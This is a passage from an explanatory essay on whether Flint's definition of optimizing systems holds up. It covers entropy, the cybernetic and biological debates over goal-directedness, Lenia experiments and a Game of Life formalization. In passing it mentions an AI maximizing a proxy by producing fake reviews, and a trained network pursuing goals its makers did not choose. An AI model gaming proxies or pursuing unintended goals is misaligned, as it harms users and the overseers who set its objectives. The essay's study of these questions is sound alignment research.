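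Ngo answered with the example of a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. If someone moves the rock out of the box, it stays there. Since nothing in that universe changes by itself, no score ever rises, and the only way to fit a utility function is to give every state the same score. Flint agreed that this case is harmless. A constant score corresponds to a target set that contains every state, and the degree of optimization is zero.

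Flint then became more open to using a ranking, provided that someone could measure how tightly it constrains the system. Ranking states by entropy, for example, would fit any closed system, and a good measure should give such a system a score close to zero, for the same reason that Flint excluded the universe. He also saw that the measure could not depend on the size or shape of a peak in the ranking, because the traveller's ranking has no peak. He asked whether Ngo knew of a suitable measure. Later researchers have proposed several.

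A ranking would also help with systems that only preserve something. One commenter imagined a highly capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a particular position, and which abandons that goal once anyone disturbs a piece. Its target set and its basin are the same, so it fails Flint's test for an optimizer, as the bottle cap does, even though it might drive off thieves and reinforce the building. Flint could perhaps reply that the whole room moves from states with a thief near the board to the smaller set of states without one, but that describes one of the AI's methods and leaves out its goal.

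The choice between sets and scores matters for a proposal called mild optimization. People often give an AI a simple proxy for what they want, such as the number of good reviews a restaurant gets. Maximizing the proxy tends to produce something they do not want, such as thousands of fake reviews. A mild optimizer would settle for a good result. One version, called a quantilizer, picks at random from the top few per cent of options.

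Flint's sets can express part of this. If there are 1,000 possible outcomes, a system that always reaches the single best one has narrowed them by about 10 bits, and one that lands somewhere in the top 10 by about 6.6 bits. But a system that tries for the maximum and often misses could land in the same top 10. A commenter who favoured Flint's approach objected that the target set describes observed behaviour, not something built into the AI, so it does not record what the AI is aiming for. Quantilizers also have a version of the register problem, because dividing one outcome into many slightly different ones changes which outcomes are in the top few per cent.

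### Entropy in a sealed box

Flint treated entropy mainly as a problem of eventual decay, but it raises a more basic difficulty long before anything decays. Suppose someone seals soil, air and fungal spores in a box, and a mushroom grows. The atoms can then take up far more arrangements than before, even though the box seems to have moved from many arrangements to a few, because the fungus grows by breaking down nutrients into products that include carbon dioxide, water and heat. The critic who gave this example concluded that no closed physical system fits Flint's definition.

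In a 2025 essay on optimization and thermodynamics, Daniel C attributes the difficulty to the reversibility of physical laws. Under reversible laws, two different microstates (complete descriptions of every particle in a system) never turn into the same one.

The halving rule halves a number and rounds down, which in binary removes the last digit, so 5, written 101, becomes 10, then 1, then 0. A reversible machine has to keep the removed digits somewhere. If it stores them in a three-digit record that starts out blank, 5 ends as 0 with the record 101, and 7 ends as 0 with the record 111. The number has gone from eight possible values to one, but the machine as a whole still has eight possible states.

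The same reasoning applies to any closed system. Suppose that every microstate in the basin reaches the target set by time T. Different starting microstates end up as different final ones, so the target set must contain at least as many microstates as the basin. Flint requires it to be smaller. (In classical physics microstates form a continuum, and the argument compares volumes instead of numbers.)

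This holds for every value of T, so Flint's suggestion of a finite time horizon does not help. It deals with the eventual collapse of the builders' house, but the count is already wrong during construction. His other suggestion, an outside source of power, opens the system but is not enough, because a lamp shining into a perfectly insulated box would heat the tree until it died. Heat must also leave and carry entropy away, as when the Earth absorbs sunlight and radiates the energy back into space as infrared. The mushroom also needs no outside power, since its food is in the soil.

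A better repair is to describe only part of the system, as Flint does in his introduction when he writes of the configuration of "some part of the universe" moving towards its targets. If the description covers only the mushroom's form, or only the number in the halving machine, many states can lead to few, because the entropy goes into things that the description leaves out. But somebody then has to choose what to leave out. This choice need not follow an agent boundary, yet it still divides the system, and Flint had insisted on studying complete systems to avoid any such division.

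Daniel C explicitly divides the world into an agent, the subsystem it optimizes and the remaining environment. The entropy that leaves the subsystem can go into the environment as waste heat, or into the agent's memory, as it does in the machine that records its discarded digits. If the agent already has information about the subsystem, it can use that information without raising entropy anywhere. For example, if the machine starts with a copy of the number in its memory, it can subtract the copy from the number, leaving 0, and keep the copy. The number and copy together have eight possible states both before and after the subtraction.

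The ball in the valley now looks less clearly like an optimizing system. When a one-kilogram ball rolls down a height of one metre and stops, friction turns about 10 joules of energy into heat. At room temperature, that multiplies the number of microstates available to the ball and its surroundings by about 2 to the power of 3.4 × 10²¹, so the states with the ball at the bottom make up nearly the whole basin when counted by microstates. Flint excluded the universe for this same reason. If he keeps the ball by describing it only by its position, someone can describe the universe by its distribution of temperatures, and it qualifies in the same way as the metal bar.

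Daniel C prefers to measure entropy by the length of the shortest program that generates a description of the state, which does not depend on an observer's beliefs. This removes one source of disagreement between observers. However, someone must still decide how to group microstates into the coarser states that the program describes, so the measure does not determine which features of a system should count.

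### Accepting the ball as an optimizer

Dovetail, the research group Altair writes for, has tried to decide how a formal definition should treat cases like these. Altair's page *Defining optimization* lists four difficult ones. One is the trivial target. After any event, someone can say that the system was optimizing for exactly what happened. Altair does not see this as a serious threat, though a good definition has to explain why. Flint's robustness requirement provides much of that explanation, because a system that is disturbed slightly rarely ends in exactly the same state.

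Flint's definition handles an ordinary bottle cap, which is also on the list, and a newer puzzle from Filan, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* (2024). In it, Filan is playing a good game of Go while the champion Shin Jinseo stands behind, unnoticed, ready to take over if Filan plays badly or vanishes. Removing Filan would make Filan's side more likely to win, so a definition that compares the world with and without Filan implies that Filan is optimizing to lose. Filan thinks Flint's definition gives the right answer, at least against a weaker opponent, because the hidden champion makes the whole system more robust.

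Ergodic systems are the third case. Given enough time, such a system passes through every part of its state space, spending time in each in proportion to its size, so it cannot stay in a small target set forever. Altair notes that physical laws are often ergodic but optimization still happens, and concludes that optimization can be a temporary property of a system's path. This is close to Flint's finite time horizon. Both allow for later decay, but neither specifies which features to count in the meantime.

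The last case is the simple attractor, which most definitions count as optimization but most people find too uninteresting to call that. Altair chooses to "bite this bullet" and accept attractors as optimizers, reserving a separate concept of agent for the more interesting cases. The ball, the metal bar and the black hole are then no longer counterexamples, but the difficulty becomes how to define an agent. Dovetail distinguishes agents from a ball rolling into a valley by saying that agents are "trying" to bring about the change, and an account of attractors does not explain what "trying" means.

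Other writers would rather narrow the definition than let it include the ball. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, argues that it should also require learning. Decades before Flint wrote, the philosopher Ernest Nagel had proposed a condition for excluding simple equilibria.

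## Had cybernetics and philosophy of biology already defined goals this way?

Nagel's condition came late in a debate about purpose that began in 1943. The debate grew out of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, and continued for decades among philosophers and biologists. They proposed definitions close to Flint's and ran into several of the same problems, including the problem of the ball in the valley.

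### Purpose as feedback

In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the field's founding paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), to wartime work by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow on predicting where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they then asked what makes behavior purposeful. The paper ignores an object's internal structure and studies only its output (the changes it makes in its surroundings) and its input (outside events that change it). This draws a boundary around the object from the start, much like the agent boundary.

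"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls behavior purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful. A roulette wheel is not, and neither is a clock, because its orderly movement leads to no final condition. Flint's definition gives the opposite answer for a pendulum clock, because its regular swing is a limit cycle, which can be a target set.

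Many purposeful systems use negative feedback, in which the remaining error controls what the system does next. Suppose a torpedo is pointing 10 degrees away from its target. If each correction removes half the error, the error falls to 5 degrees, then 2.5, then 1.25. If each correction is two and a half times the error, the torpedo ends up 15 degrees off on the other side, then 22.5 degrees off on the first side, and the error keeps growing. The program for √2 fails the same way when the first guess is too large. Rosenblueth and his co-authors compared a machine that overcorrects like this to patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

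"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also allowed for purposeful behavior without feedback during the action. For example, a snake striking at a frog probably moves too fast for its eyes to guide the strike. A single strike would barely meet Flint's definition, because the frog can make the snake miss by hopping aside.

The 1943 scheme excludes a ball rolling downhill because of where its energy comes from, regardless of goals. Only active behavior, in which the object itself supplies the energy, can be purposeful, and the ball's energy comes from whatever raised it up the slope. But Rosenblueth and colleagues also class a bird's soaring flight as passive, since the energy comes from the air. A hawk soaring towards its prey would then have no purpose, which is a serious drawback of excluding the ball this way.

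### Sommerhoff's directive correlation

In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff defined goal-directedness as a match between a response and its circumstances, which he called directive correlation. One earlier event must determine both the response and the circumstances. If that event had been different, within some range, both would have changed so that together they still produced the goal, which a mismatched pair would not have done.

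An anti-aircraft gun that tracks a plane is an example. The plane's position and speed determine both where it will be when the shell arrives and, through the gun's sights, where the gun points. If the plane had been 100 metres further north, the gun would have pointed further north too, and the shell would still have hit. A gun that hits by luck does not qualify, because a different flight path would not have changed its aim.

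In Sommerhoff's definition, the range over which the earlier event can vary plays much the same role as Flint's basin, and the goal corresponds to Flint's target set. Both definitions depend on what would have happened in other circumstances, so one success is not enough to satisfy either. Sommerhoff, however, needs to separate the response from the circumstance it must match, while Flint tries to avoid any such division. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby restated Sommerhoff's idea in set theory in 1958 and 1959, according to *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)*, an index to his journal.

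### Nagel's persistence and plasticity

Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, defended what he called the system-property view, on which a whole system is goal-directed because of how its parts work together, whatever anybody intended. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, defines the two main requirements, plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it can reach that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is persistent if it responds to disturbances, within a certain range, with compensating changes that keep it on course. A disturbance is anything that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated.

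Nagel's standard example is the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90%. The kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. When someone drinks or sweats, both rates change in the direction that restores the usual water content.

Plasticity corresponds to Flint's broad basin, and persistence to his requirement that a system keep moving towards its targets despite perturbations. The accounts differ over systems that only preserve something. The AI that only guards a chess set does not meet Flint's definition but is persistent in Nagel's sense, because it drives off thieves who would otherwise move the pieces.

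Tugby also notes that the system-property view separates a machine's goal from its designer's intentions. Rosenblueth and Wiener wrote in 1950 that a weapon could turn out to be organized to kill innocent people even though its designer did not intend this. Flint's definition also separates the two, which is useful to anyone worried that a trained network might pursue a goal its makers did not choose.

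### The marble in the bowl

Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, describes a marble that returns to the bottom of a bowl from any side (plasticity) and after any moderate push (persistence), yet hardly anyone thinks the marble has a goal. Nagel wrote that if every return to equilibrium counted as goal-directed, the label would apply to "well nigh all processes" and would be superfluous. Altair could accept a label that broad for optimizers by keeping a separate concept of agent, but Nagel had no second concept.

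One way out is to count a system as goal-directed only if people take an interest in its end state. Bedau rejects this because there are surely organisms that nobody will ever discover, and they still have goals. Caring where a marble ends up also does not give the marble a goal.

Nagel's own reply, published in 1977, adapted a requirement of Sommerhoff's called orthogonality. Within certain limits, any value of one variable that governs the system must be compatible with any value of the others. Flint's ball in a valley fails this test because its distance from the bottom determines the force pulling it back. If the valley's height in metres is x²/20 at a horizontal distance of x metres from the bottom, the force on a one-kilogram ball is about 1 newton at one metre and about 2 newtons at two metres.

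The robot that carries the ball to the bottom meets the requirement only while it is switched off, when its arm could be set to push with any force wherever the ball is. Once the robot is running, its program makes the push depend on the ball's position, just as gravity and the slope do for the ball alone. Applied to working systems, the requirement therefore excludes the robot too, along with most of the systems Nagel wanted to include.

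He therefore set aside any dependence that the system itself creates. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up, which reduces the supply of steam. When the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, because no law of nature links the two. A robot with its sensors unplugged is similar.

Bedau answered that someone can also take a bowl apart. If the bowl shatters, the marble's position no longer determines a force that pushes it back to the bottom. A bulldozer can likewise flatten Flint's valley. To exclude the ball, Nagel would have to treat the valley's shape like a law of nature but the robot's wiring as part of the system, and there is no good reason to do that.

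Nagel did not make it clear which variables he had in mind, so Bedau tried several readings.

| Requirement | Problem |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | Admits a pendulum on a rubber band whose length varies with temperature |
| At least two independent forces restore the goal state | Admits a steel pendulum with a magnet under it |
| The restoring forces are also coordinated | Excludes the blood system, because kidneys and muscles each respond only to the blood |
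| Restoring forces are independent of disturbing forces | Excludes most goal-directed systems that work properly |
| As above, except for dependence that the system itself creates | Admits the marble again |
| The link between disturbance and restoration is not simple and direct | Admits pendulums with needlessly complicated mechanisms |

For the last row he imagined a pendulum on a rubber band in a chamber whose temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. Adding any number of such links would not give the pendulum a goal.

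The robot is still far more retargetable than the ball, but retargetability comes in degrees. An engine governor with an adjustable speed setting would fall somewhere between them. Flint does not use retargetability to decide which systems qualify.

Bedau concluded that the missing element is value. He imagined a creature with an organ of balance built like a marble in a bowl. The marble moves exactly as it would in an ordinary bowl, but now its movement is good for the creature, and it is part of a goal-directed system. On this account, the marble's dynamics alone can't determine whether it belongs to such a system. The account also requires a theory of what can have interests, which Bedau grants to plants but not to a whirlpool in a bathtub. This is awkward for alignment because a powerful AI might steer the world towards a state that benefits nobody, itself included, and would then seem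 to lack a goal.

### Goals that nobody reaches

The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a different set of problems in 1959. If observers identify a system's goal by watching it succeed, they cannot identify the goal of a system that always fails. The overshooting torpedo never hits anything, so its record looks no more purposeful than that of a machine with no target. Sometimes the goal does not exist, as when a salmon swims towards its home stream after the stream has dried up.

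Scheffler also described a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. Its behavior fits the goal of catching a bird as well as it fits the goal of catching a mouse. The cat's intentions would settle which goal it has, but the system-property view was supposed to explain goals without appealing to intentions.

One repair is to ask what the cat would do in other circumstances. If a mouse had appeared, the cat would have pounced. Flint's definition already depends on what a system would do in other circumstances, so a sapling is an optimizing system today even if somebody burns it tomorrow.

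The repair doesn't handle all of Scheffler's cases. The salmon's home stream is dry, so no future state has the salmon there, and being there cannot count as the target. The cat would probably also pounce on a small bird, so "the cat has a mouse" and "the cat has something to eat" both remain candidates for the target. If the imagined circumstances can differ from the real ones without limit, almost any system would reach almost any outcome under some of them.

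Tugby compares this with philosophers' trouble defining fragility. A glass is fragile, roughly, if it would break when struck, but packing it in foam stops it from breaking without making it less fragile. Attempts to list the circumstances in which a fragile thing would break tend to admit counterexamples or become trivial. He explores the possibility that goal-directedness is a basic power of some systems that can't be reduced to a list of what they would do.

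Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, judges that the system-property view has failed because no version can at once exclude the marble, pick out a single goal, and allow for goals that are missing or never reached. He adds that persistence describes people poorly, since they often give up or change their minds. Their behavior counts as goal-directed because they represent what they want.

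The underlying disagreement is whether to look for a goal in behavior or inside the system. The biologist Ernst Mayr located goals inside, in a genetic program produced by evolution. Nagel objected that nobody can observe such a program when judging whether an animal has a goal, and Patrick Suppes agreed in his *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited and Other Essays*. Okasha thinks this objection confuses how people recognize goals with what goals are. He finds the idea of a genetic program dubious for other reasons, and considers an inner representation of the goal a better candidate. If the processes biologists call goal-directed turn out not to share this feature, he thinks people are probably projecting goals onto them.

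Inferring representations from behavior is risky, however. *Portia* spiders make long detours around obstacles to reach their prey and seem to plan the route. In experiments, the spiders turned according to whether they could see horizontal lines, a simple rule that requires no plan.

Flint can accept much of this, because he defines optimization without making claims about representations. Scheffler's cat is a problem for a theory of what the cat wants, but less of a problem for a theory of where the room containing the cat will end up, unless someone uses that theory to infer what the cat wants.

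### Fields and attractors

More recent work has revived the behavioral approach but no longer relies on feedback inside an object. The biologist Daniel McShea proposed that larger structures, which he calls fields, direct the things within them. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) applies this field theory to dung beetles, which use polarized light from the sky to hold their course. The light is present everywhere a beetle might wander, so it can guide the beetle back on course after a slip. The light needs no intention to do this. Field theory keeps Nagel's idea that all goal-directed phenomena share features of behavior, but it puts the source of direction outside the beetle, while Flint does not look for a source in any one part. A valley also surrounds a marble and directs it from wherever it is, so field theory alone does not solve the marble problem.

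Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, defines a goal as an attractor of a dynamical system that is far from equilibrium, meaning that the system needs a continuing flow of energy to maintain itself. Most of the traditional signs of purpose follow from this definition. Many starting states lead to the same end (equifinality) because they lie in one basin of attraction. The system is persistent because a perturbation that leaves it inside the basin does not change where it ends up. It is plastic because it can reach the attractor by different routes from different states. Negative feedback describes how deviations shrink along those routes.

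This definition adds an energy condition to Flint's. A marble at rest does not count because it needs no energy, while a tree counts because it does. The condition also lets a system export entropy, which a sealed box cannot do. But flames and hurricanes also need a constant flow of energy and can recover from small disturbances, so they seem to count too.

### An experiment on patterns in a grid

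Heylighen's condition caused a problem for an experiment on Lenia, a continuous cellular automaton. Lenia is a grid of cells, each with a value between 0 and 1, all updated by the same rule at every step. The rule takes a weighted average of the values of a cell's neighbors, and a fixed function of that average determines whether the cell's value grows or decays. Under some rules, certain patterns, which researchers call creatures, hold together and travel across the grid.

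Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, hid parts of the grid from four such creatures. A cell near a hidden region averages only the neighbors it can still detect. If 30% of the weight falls on hidden cells, the rule divides the weighted sum of the visible cells by 0.7, so the hidden cells do not count as zeros. The team built ten environments with different arrangements of hidden regions and, in each one, ran each creature from the center once for each of 360 starting directions. Each creature therefore had 3,600 runs of 2,000 steps each.

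To judge whether a creature had survived, the team first measured its normal form. They took 5,400 snapshots of each creature in open space, sorted the cell values in each snapshot from highest to lowest, and found how far the sorted lists usually varied. A creature had recovered if its list returned to that range and stayed there, on average, for five steps. It was dead if its total value fell almost to zero. The remaining creatures turned into something else or grew without limit. The measure ignores a creature's position and heading, as intended. It also ignores how the cells are arranged, so two different patterns could in principle score the same, but the team found that it separated the outcomes they cared about.

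Three of the four creatures tended to turn away from hidden regions or skirt their edges, although nobody had designed them to. The fourth, S1s, usually died on contact. To find out why, the team placed a permanent hidden patch of three cells by three at each point on each creature's body. A patch on the right flank turned a creature left, and one on the left flank turned it right. The points that caused the sharpest turns lay next to points where a patch killed the creature or destroyed its form, and creatures made large turns only when their bodies became badly distorted and recovered slowly. Patches were lethal along most of the front of S1s, so it had little chance to turn before it died.

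Cool and colleagues explain these results with basins. A creature's attractor contains its normal form at every position and heading, so a creature can change direction and still be in its target set. Perturbations that push it close to the edge of its basin change its heading most. The creature recovers its shape but not its old direction, much as Flint's tree regains its full size but not its old shape. The explanation fits the three creatures that turned, but it does not predict which way they would turn. The team says these creatures need not have turned away from danger.

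Under Heylighen's account, these creatures would have no goals because Lenia has no variable that corresponds to energy. The team thinks this is the wrong reason to exclude them, and suggests that the shape of a basin might place marbles, Lenia creatures and animals on a single scale of goal-directedness. They have not derived such a measure, so they leave the question open. Mapping a whole basin in a grid of this size is computationally intractable, and hiding cells explores only one slice of it. They tested four creatures with one kind of perturbation, and cannot yet tell from a rule alone whether its creatures will turn away.

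A marble in a long horizontal gutter has both features that the team considers necessary for avoidance, a free variable and perturbations that shift it, but it avoids nothing. Its position along the gutter is free to vary, and a diagonal push moves it to a new resting place at the bottom. A measure would therefore have to add further conditions to these two.

### Goals that come from staying alive

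Other researchers think no description of basins is enough to define a goal. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, argue that returning to an attractor is too permissive a test, since a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all do it. They look instead at where the standard of success comes from. A thermostat's user sets its target temperature. A cell's molecules make the membrane that holds them together, and the cell falls apart if this process stops. On this view, keeping itself going is the cell's own goal, and the flame does not qualify because it does not build the wick that sustains it.

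Particular goals, such as finding food, then need a connection to survival. Barandiaran and Rama's *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* treats them as temporary attractors in an organism's interaction with its surroundings, connected to its self-maintenance by means-end relations. *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, CLEA's description of a research project in Brussels, also makes survival the primary goal and gives the heart's pumping of blood as a subordinate one.

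This account classifies Flint's examples differently. Of the tree, the ball and the robot moving a vase, only the tree has goals of its own. The robot has none, however many obstacles it overcomes, because its target comes from a programmer and it does not rebuild itself. Flint would rate the robot as a strong case of optimization.

The account gives a clear reason to exclude the marble, which the system-property view lacks. Its weakness is behavior that works against survival. A salmon that swims upstream to spawn may die soon afterward, so the account has to stretch self-maintenance beyond the individual to include this behavior. The torpedo from 1943 is a harder case. It corrects its course to follow a moving ship and destroys itself on arrival, and the danger to the ship's crew is the same whether or not the goal is the torpedo's own.

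## Can Flint's definition be made exact in a simple world?

Arguments about trees and torpedoes are hard to settle partly because nobody can write down the full state of a tree. In 2021 two AI safety researchers, Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar, tried out Flint's terms in a world where this is possible, Conway's Game of Life (Life for short). Life is an endless grid of square cells, each either live or dead.

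All the cells change together, and each cell's next state depends only on its present state and its eight neighbors. A live cell with two or three live neighbors stays live, a dead cell with exactly three becomes live, and every other cell is dead at the next step. In a horizontal row of three live cells, the middle one has two live neighbors and survives, the ends have one each and die, and the cells directly above and below the middle have three each and come alive. The row is now vertical, and one step later it is horizontal again.

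Altair's *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* (2022) gives several reasons why Life suits this kind of work. Life has no randomness, so the starting board determines everything that follows. It has space and a maximum speed at which one cell can influence another. Its rules are simple, but it can carry out any computation. Carlini, in *Improved Logic Gates on Conway's Game of Life*, builds circuits in which small moving patterns carry the signals. Anything in Life that might count as an agent consists of cells that follow the same rules as all the others, so Life has no built-in agent boundary.

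### Putting a pattern into a context

Krakovna and Kumar define a "pattern" as an assignment of live or dead to every cell in the grid. They represent an agent as a pattern with finitely many live cells. Its environment, which they call a context, is also a pattern.

To put agent p into context c, they need a third pattern, the mask m, which marks the cells that the agent will fill. The combined board takes its value at each cell (i, j) by this rule:

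board(i, j) = p(i, j) if m(i, j) is true, and c(i, j) otherwise

By default, the mask covers the agent's live cells and every cell touching them. A block is four live cells in a square, so its mask covers 16 cells, 12 of them dead. The mask therefore clears a small margin around the agent, and the context supplies all the other cells.

A property is a set of boards, and it plays the part of Flint's target set. A run achieves a property P if at least one board in the run belongs to P. Krakovna and Kumar then define robustness as follows:

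A pattern p is robust for P within a set of contexts C if, for every context c in C, the run that starts with p placed in c achieves P.

The basin of attraction is the largest set of contexts within which p is robust for P. The same definition also gives the minimal property, which is the smallest P that p reliably achieves within a given C. The minimal property is close to what alignment researchers call a behavioral objective, the goal a system seems to have based on its behavior in a range of situations.

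Requiring a run to reach P at a single step is a weak condition. A stronger version requires the run to stay in P from some step onwards. The two versions agree if P is stable, meaning that a board in P always leads to another board in P. We can make any property stable by adding every board that its members eventually lead to, but this may make the target much larger.

Flint's perturbations can change cells partway through a run, but this definition doesn't allow that. Any disturbance has to be in the context from the start, for example as a moving pattern on course to hit the agent after 500 steps. This keeps everything within Life's rules, but it excludes some perturbations. Some boards have no possible predecessor, so an experimenter could create one by hand but no collision could produce one.

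Krakovna and Kumar matched four of Flint's examples with objects in Life.

| Flint's example | Counterpart in Life | Optimizing? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped bottle | Block | No | It persists but brings about nothing more specific |
| Satellite | Glider, five live cells that move one cell diagonally every four steps | No | A disturbance can redirect it, and it does not return to its old path |
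| Ball in a valley | Eater, a still pattern that absorbs gliders and regains its shape | Yes | Boards with different numbers of incoming gliders all end as the eater alone |
| Ball in a valley with a robot | Mobile eater (hypothetical) | Yes | It would go looking for other patterns to absorb |

The block and the eater differ in their minimal properties. Suppose we place the block in ten contexts, each with a different arrangement of motionless patterns far from it. Nothing moves, so the ten boards stay as they are, and the smallest property that covers them has ten members. Ten contexts with zero to nine well-spaced gliders heading for an eater all lead to the same board, so the smallest property has one member.

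The eater absorbs gliders only if they arrive along particular diagonal lanes, and it fails if two come too close together. Krakovna and Kumar first claimed that it could absorb any kind of moving pattern, but withdrew the claim after a reader's comment. The same reader objected to their original account of the eater's basin, which included only contexts with incoming gliders. Many other contexts end the same way because their contents die out on their own. For example, a lone live cell has no live neighbors, so it dies after one step.

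### When every pattern qualifies

Stray cells also caused a bigger problem. In the first published version, Krakovna and Kumar listed the empty board as an optimizing system, because it recovers when small groups of cells that cannot sustain themselves are added. They later realized that every finite pattern does the same. If a lone cell is added ten squares from a block, the cell dies in one step and leaves only the block, and the same happens with fifty scattered lone cells. By this criterion any finite pattern is an optimizing system, which they thought "not very interesting", so they removed the empty board from their examples.

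Removing the example does not change the definition. The block is still robust for "the block alone" within a huge set of contexts. If someone deletes one of its four cells, that cell has three live neighbors and comes back at the next step. The block is kept off the list of optimizing systems by a judgment that these contexts should not count.

One reader accepted a definition that includes every pattern, and proposed a notion of independence instead of narrowing it. If two planets 20 light-years from Earth are about to collide, the universe as a whole tends towards that collision whatever people on Earth do. The universe is therefore an optimizing system, but the collision and the people are separate parts of it. Likewise, a lone cell far from an eater dies before either can affect the other, so the two can be analyzed separately.

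Another way to separate them is to remove the pattern and see whether the outcome still occurs. The lone cell dies with or without the block, while the glider flies on if the eater is missing. But Filan's hidden Go champion example is a problem for this test too. If a second eater stands further along the same lane, the glider disappears whether or not the first eater is there, so the test gives the first eater no credit for a glider it absorbed.

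### How large is a set of boards?

Flint's definition requires a target set smaller than the basin, so it needs a measure of size. Krakovna and Kumar did not settle on one because none of the measures they considered was clearly right.

Counting works when the number of boards is finite. In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (2024), Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul counted the surroundings that a glider can survive. They used 78 cells, enough to hold a glider and the two layers of cells around it. Of the 2⁷⁸ ways to fill these cells, about 1.44 × 10¹⁷ have a glider in the center, and the glider lasts to the next step in only about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ of those, or one in 786. These fillings form a basin for the target "still a glider", following the division of disturbances into destructive and nondestructive ones in Randall Beer's earlier *The Cognitive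 Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014). The figure makes gliders look more fragile than they usually are because it weights every filling equally. Half the surrounding cells are live in a typical filling, whereas most of a Life board that has settled down is empty.

On the infinite grid, counting doesn't give a useful comparison, because infinitely many contexts leave the eater alone on the board and infinitely many boards contain a glider. Counting also doesn't account for what the boards contain.

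Another candidate is the average size of the boards in a set, measured by either the number of live cells or the smallest rectangle that encloses them. A target of a million small boards then counts as smaller than a target of one large board, although the single board is far more specific.

The third is the length of the shortest program that describes the set, its Kolmogorov complexity. "All boards" has a very short description, so the least demanding target possible would count as tiny, while a single board with a jumble of live cells would count as enormous. Kolmogorov complexity also can't be calculated by any general procedure. Levin complexity, a variant that also counts the program's running time, can be calculated, but it still makes "all boards" small.

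### Surroundings that change the target

Retargetability also needs a measure of size, in this case for changes to a pattern. Krakovna and Kumar call a pattern p retargetable for a set of possible goals if there is one set of contexts C such that, for each goal, some small change to p gives a pattern that is robust for that goal within C. Because C is the same for every goal, all the altered patterns must be robust in the same surroundings. Krakovna and Kumar left out Flint's duality because they found it hard to distinguish from retargetability.

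One of their examples is a glider gun, a pattern that sends out an endless stream of gliders. Each goal is for a glider to appear in a particular one of the four quadrants around the gun. Rotating the gun switches it from one goal to another. This is a small change if size means complexity, because "rotate by 90 degrees" is a short description, but a large one if size means the number of cells that differ. C contains only motionless patterns that lie clear of the gun and its firing path in all four positions.

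The other example is a pattern that works as a Turing machine, a simple model of a general computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. If the machine computes a function f, writing x on its input tape directs it towards the boards where its output tape holds f(x). Writing a short input is a small change by any of the measures. As with the gun, C contains only motionless patterns that do not touch the machine.

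The quiet surroundings matter because gliders could change the input from x to y before the machine read it. If C included such a context, the machine would output f(y) and miss its original target, unless f(x) and f(y) were the same. If a programmer can easily change an input, a few well-aimed gliders might change it too. Krakovna and Kumar therefore suspect, but have not proved, that it is difficult for a pattern to be both robust and retargetable.

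The conflict depends on whether the surroundings can make the retargeting change. A reader who knows Life in detail suggested surrounding a pattern with copies of a device whose outer wall collapses predictably when a glider hits it and then rebuilds itself. Nobody had built one, and the reader expected it to recover so slowly that a second glider a million steps later could still destroy it. But a machine behind such a wall could keep an easily altered input and withstand any single glider, though its owner would also need a way through the wall to retarget it.

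Such protection is rare in Life, where changing one cell usually destroys an elaborate pattern. In 2021 it was still an open problem whether any pattern could recover from a change to any single cell.

### The line that the mask draws

The mask separates an agent from its environment, which Flint had set out to avoid. It is weaker than a full agent boundary because it applies only at the moment when the agent enters the context, and it does not restrict what passes between the two sides to observations and actions. After that moment there is a single board, with no record of which cells came from the agent. A glider, for example, leaves its original mask within a few steps. Krakovna and Kumar accept that finding the agent again later would take a further operation, which they had not worked out.

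They introduced the mask because, in a deterministic world, they saw no other way to give meaning to the question "What would this agent do in a different context?" Flint made a similar division in *Agency in Conway's Game of Life* (2021). Someone chooses the contents of a 10²⁰ by 10²⁰ corner of a 10³⁰ by 10³⁰ grid, and the rest is random. Flint asked whether any choice could make the whole grid look like a smiley face after 10⁶⁰ steps. A reader pointed out that the opposite corner might hold the same pattern rotated by 180 degrees, with everything in between empty. The grid would then stay symmetrical forever, so it could never show a smiley face. Flint therefore required the choice to work for at least 99% of the possible fillings.

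This is robustness in Krakovna and Kumar's sense, with the corner as the mask and the smiley face as the property. Flint conjectured that any pattern able to do this would have to perceive, think and act much as an AI does. Several readers disagreed, arguing that the designer knows the rules and the odds in advance, so a fixed program might clear away the random debris and draw the face without learning anything.

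A counterfactual does not always need such a line. Flint's original question, whether a whole system would still reach its target from a different state, compares complete states, and Life's rules determine the answer for any board. But this question does not single out the eater, because the eater alone, the block alone and the empty board are all endpoints of runs from many other boards. Flint could accept that, since he thinks the world is full of basins. Crediting the eater with absorbing the gliders requires keeping it fixed while varying its surroundings, and so deciding which cells are the eater.

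Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, reached a similar point while trying to define action in worlds like Life. The rules determine everything that happens, or at least its probability, so no object can make something happen beyond what the rules produce. Biehl and Polani instead compare possible histories. An object acts at time t if, in another possible history, a different object occupies the same cells at t with identical surroundings, and the two objects differ at t + 1. No one could then predict from the surroundings alone which of the two futures would follow.

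Their objects are patterns spread over both space and time, so the dividing line can move with a glider and vanish when the glider does. But their definition starts from an "entity-set", a list of the patterns that count as objects, which has to come from a separate criterion. They also rely on this list, or on a future account of goals, to keep purely random events from counting as actions.

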